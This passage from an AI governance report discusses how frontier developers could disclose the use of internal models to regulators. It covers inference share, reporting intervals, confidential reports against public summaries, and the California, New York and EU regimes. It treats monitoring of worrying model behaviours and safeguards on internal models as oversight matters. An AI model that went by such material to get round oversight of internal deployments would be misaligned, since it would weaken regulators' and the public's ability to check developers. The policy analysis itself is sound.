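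Inference is the computation that models use to produce answers. The most useful figure to know about scale is the share of a company's internal inference that goes to its internal models rather than its public ones. A rising share would suggest that the company was automating more of its research. The figure is also one of the most sensitive, because a sudden change could reveal the company's plans. Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing it could push rivals to speed up their own research. The race models discussed earlier support this concern in some conditions, but only when rivals see the figure.

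None of the proposed questions covers a model's training compute. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company was running, but gave this a lower priority. A company could therefore answer every question fully without revealing the size of its largest training run or how many unreleased models it had.

Industry groups object to the work involved. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Stateline that California's bill would create "a new layer of operational burdens" through vague requirements. Charnock and colleagues did not calculate the cost, but expect most of it to come from setting up the system, since developers already produce much of the material. They suggest four questions for a company that cannot answer them all:

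- Which worrying behaviours does it watch for, and how would it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards do the internal models have?
- How many changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. The earlier reports matter because Anthropic's internal models have recently been slightly less than 90 days ahead of its public ones, so a quarterly report could describe a model that the company had already replaced.

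Oversight also depends on companies' reports being true. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later, but that is optimistic for facts nobody can check. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company can also mislead by leaving things out. Direct access is a better check. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment.

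### Confidential reports and public summaries

Under most proposals, developers would give sensitive details to a regulator or evaluator and publish a summary. This answers the objections about trade secrets and security fairly well, although every extra reader makes a leak more likely. It also depends on regulators being able to understand the details and notice when something is missing.

California's summaries go to an agency that mainly responds to disasters such as fires and earthquakes. Developers write the summaries themselves, and SB 53 does not require the agency to inspect the models. The agency must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. New York's office can pass summaries to other parts of government. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators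 to share them securely between states. A state with few AI experts could then draw on another state's work.

The public would still learn very little. From January 2027 California has to publish an anonymised yearly report on safety incidents and whistleblowers' complaints, but the report does not have to cover internal use. The law protects employees who raise concerns only if their job includes managing the risk of serious incidents, so it might not protect an engineer who knows how large a training run was.

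Europe's experience with training data shows that a required public summary may not be useful. By August 2026 researchers had found 39 of the summaries that the AI Act requires and thought that about 20 were missing, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Blankvoort and colleagues had assessed only five by March. The prospect of fines apparently persuaded more companies to publish, but most of the summaries earned only a C for transparency, and no developer named the particular websites it had crawled. Google published one document for a whole family of models, which made it hard to tell which data went into which model.

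People disagree about whether confidential reporting is enough. Stix and colleagues propose giving critical information to selected staff and government agencies, which would work if the aim is to let experts find and fix dangerous problems. METR argues that developers who impose risks on the public owe it an account of how they manage those risks, and that people have a right to prepare for large changes and influence them. Confidential reports don't meet either demand, and they leave voters unable to judge whether the regulator is doing its job.

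The public version of Anthropic's August risk report did not show how close the company was to its own warning threshold. Readers found out because METR had seen the private version and could publish its opinion. A regulator with the same documents would need similar freedom to correct a misleading public summary. Otherwise, confidential reporting could increase public trust without giving the public more information.

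Some facts about scale are also much less sensitive than others. A statement like Anthropic's about 10^26 FLOP gives rivals little help. A yearly count of unreleased models above a threshold would reveal even less about any one company if a regulator combined the figures from all of them. New York could collect and publish such a count without a new law, because its office can decide what developers include when they register. The office's first annual report, due in 2028, can contain any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.
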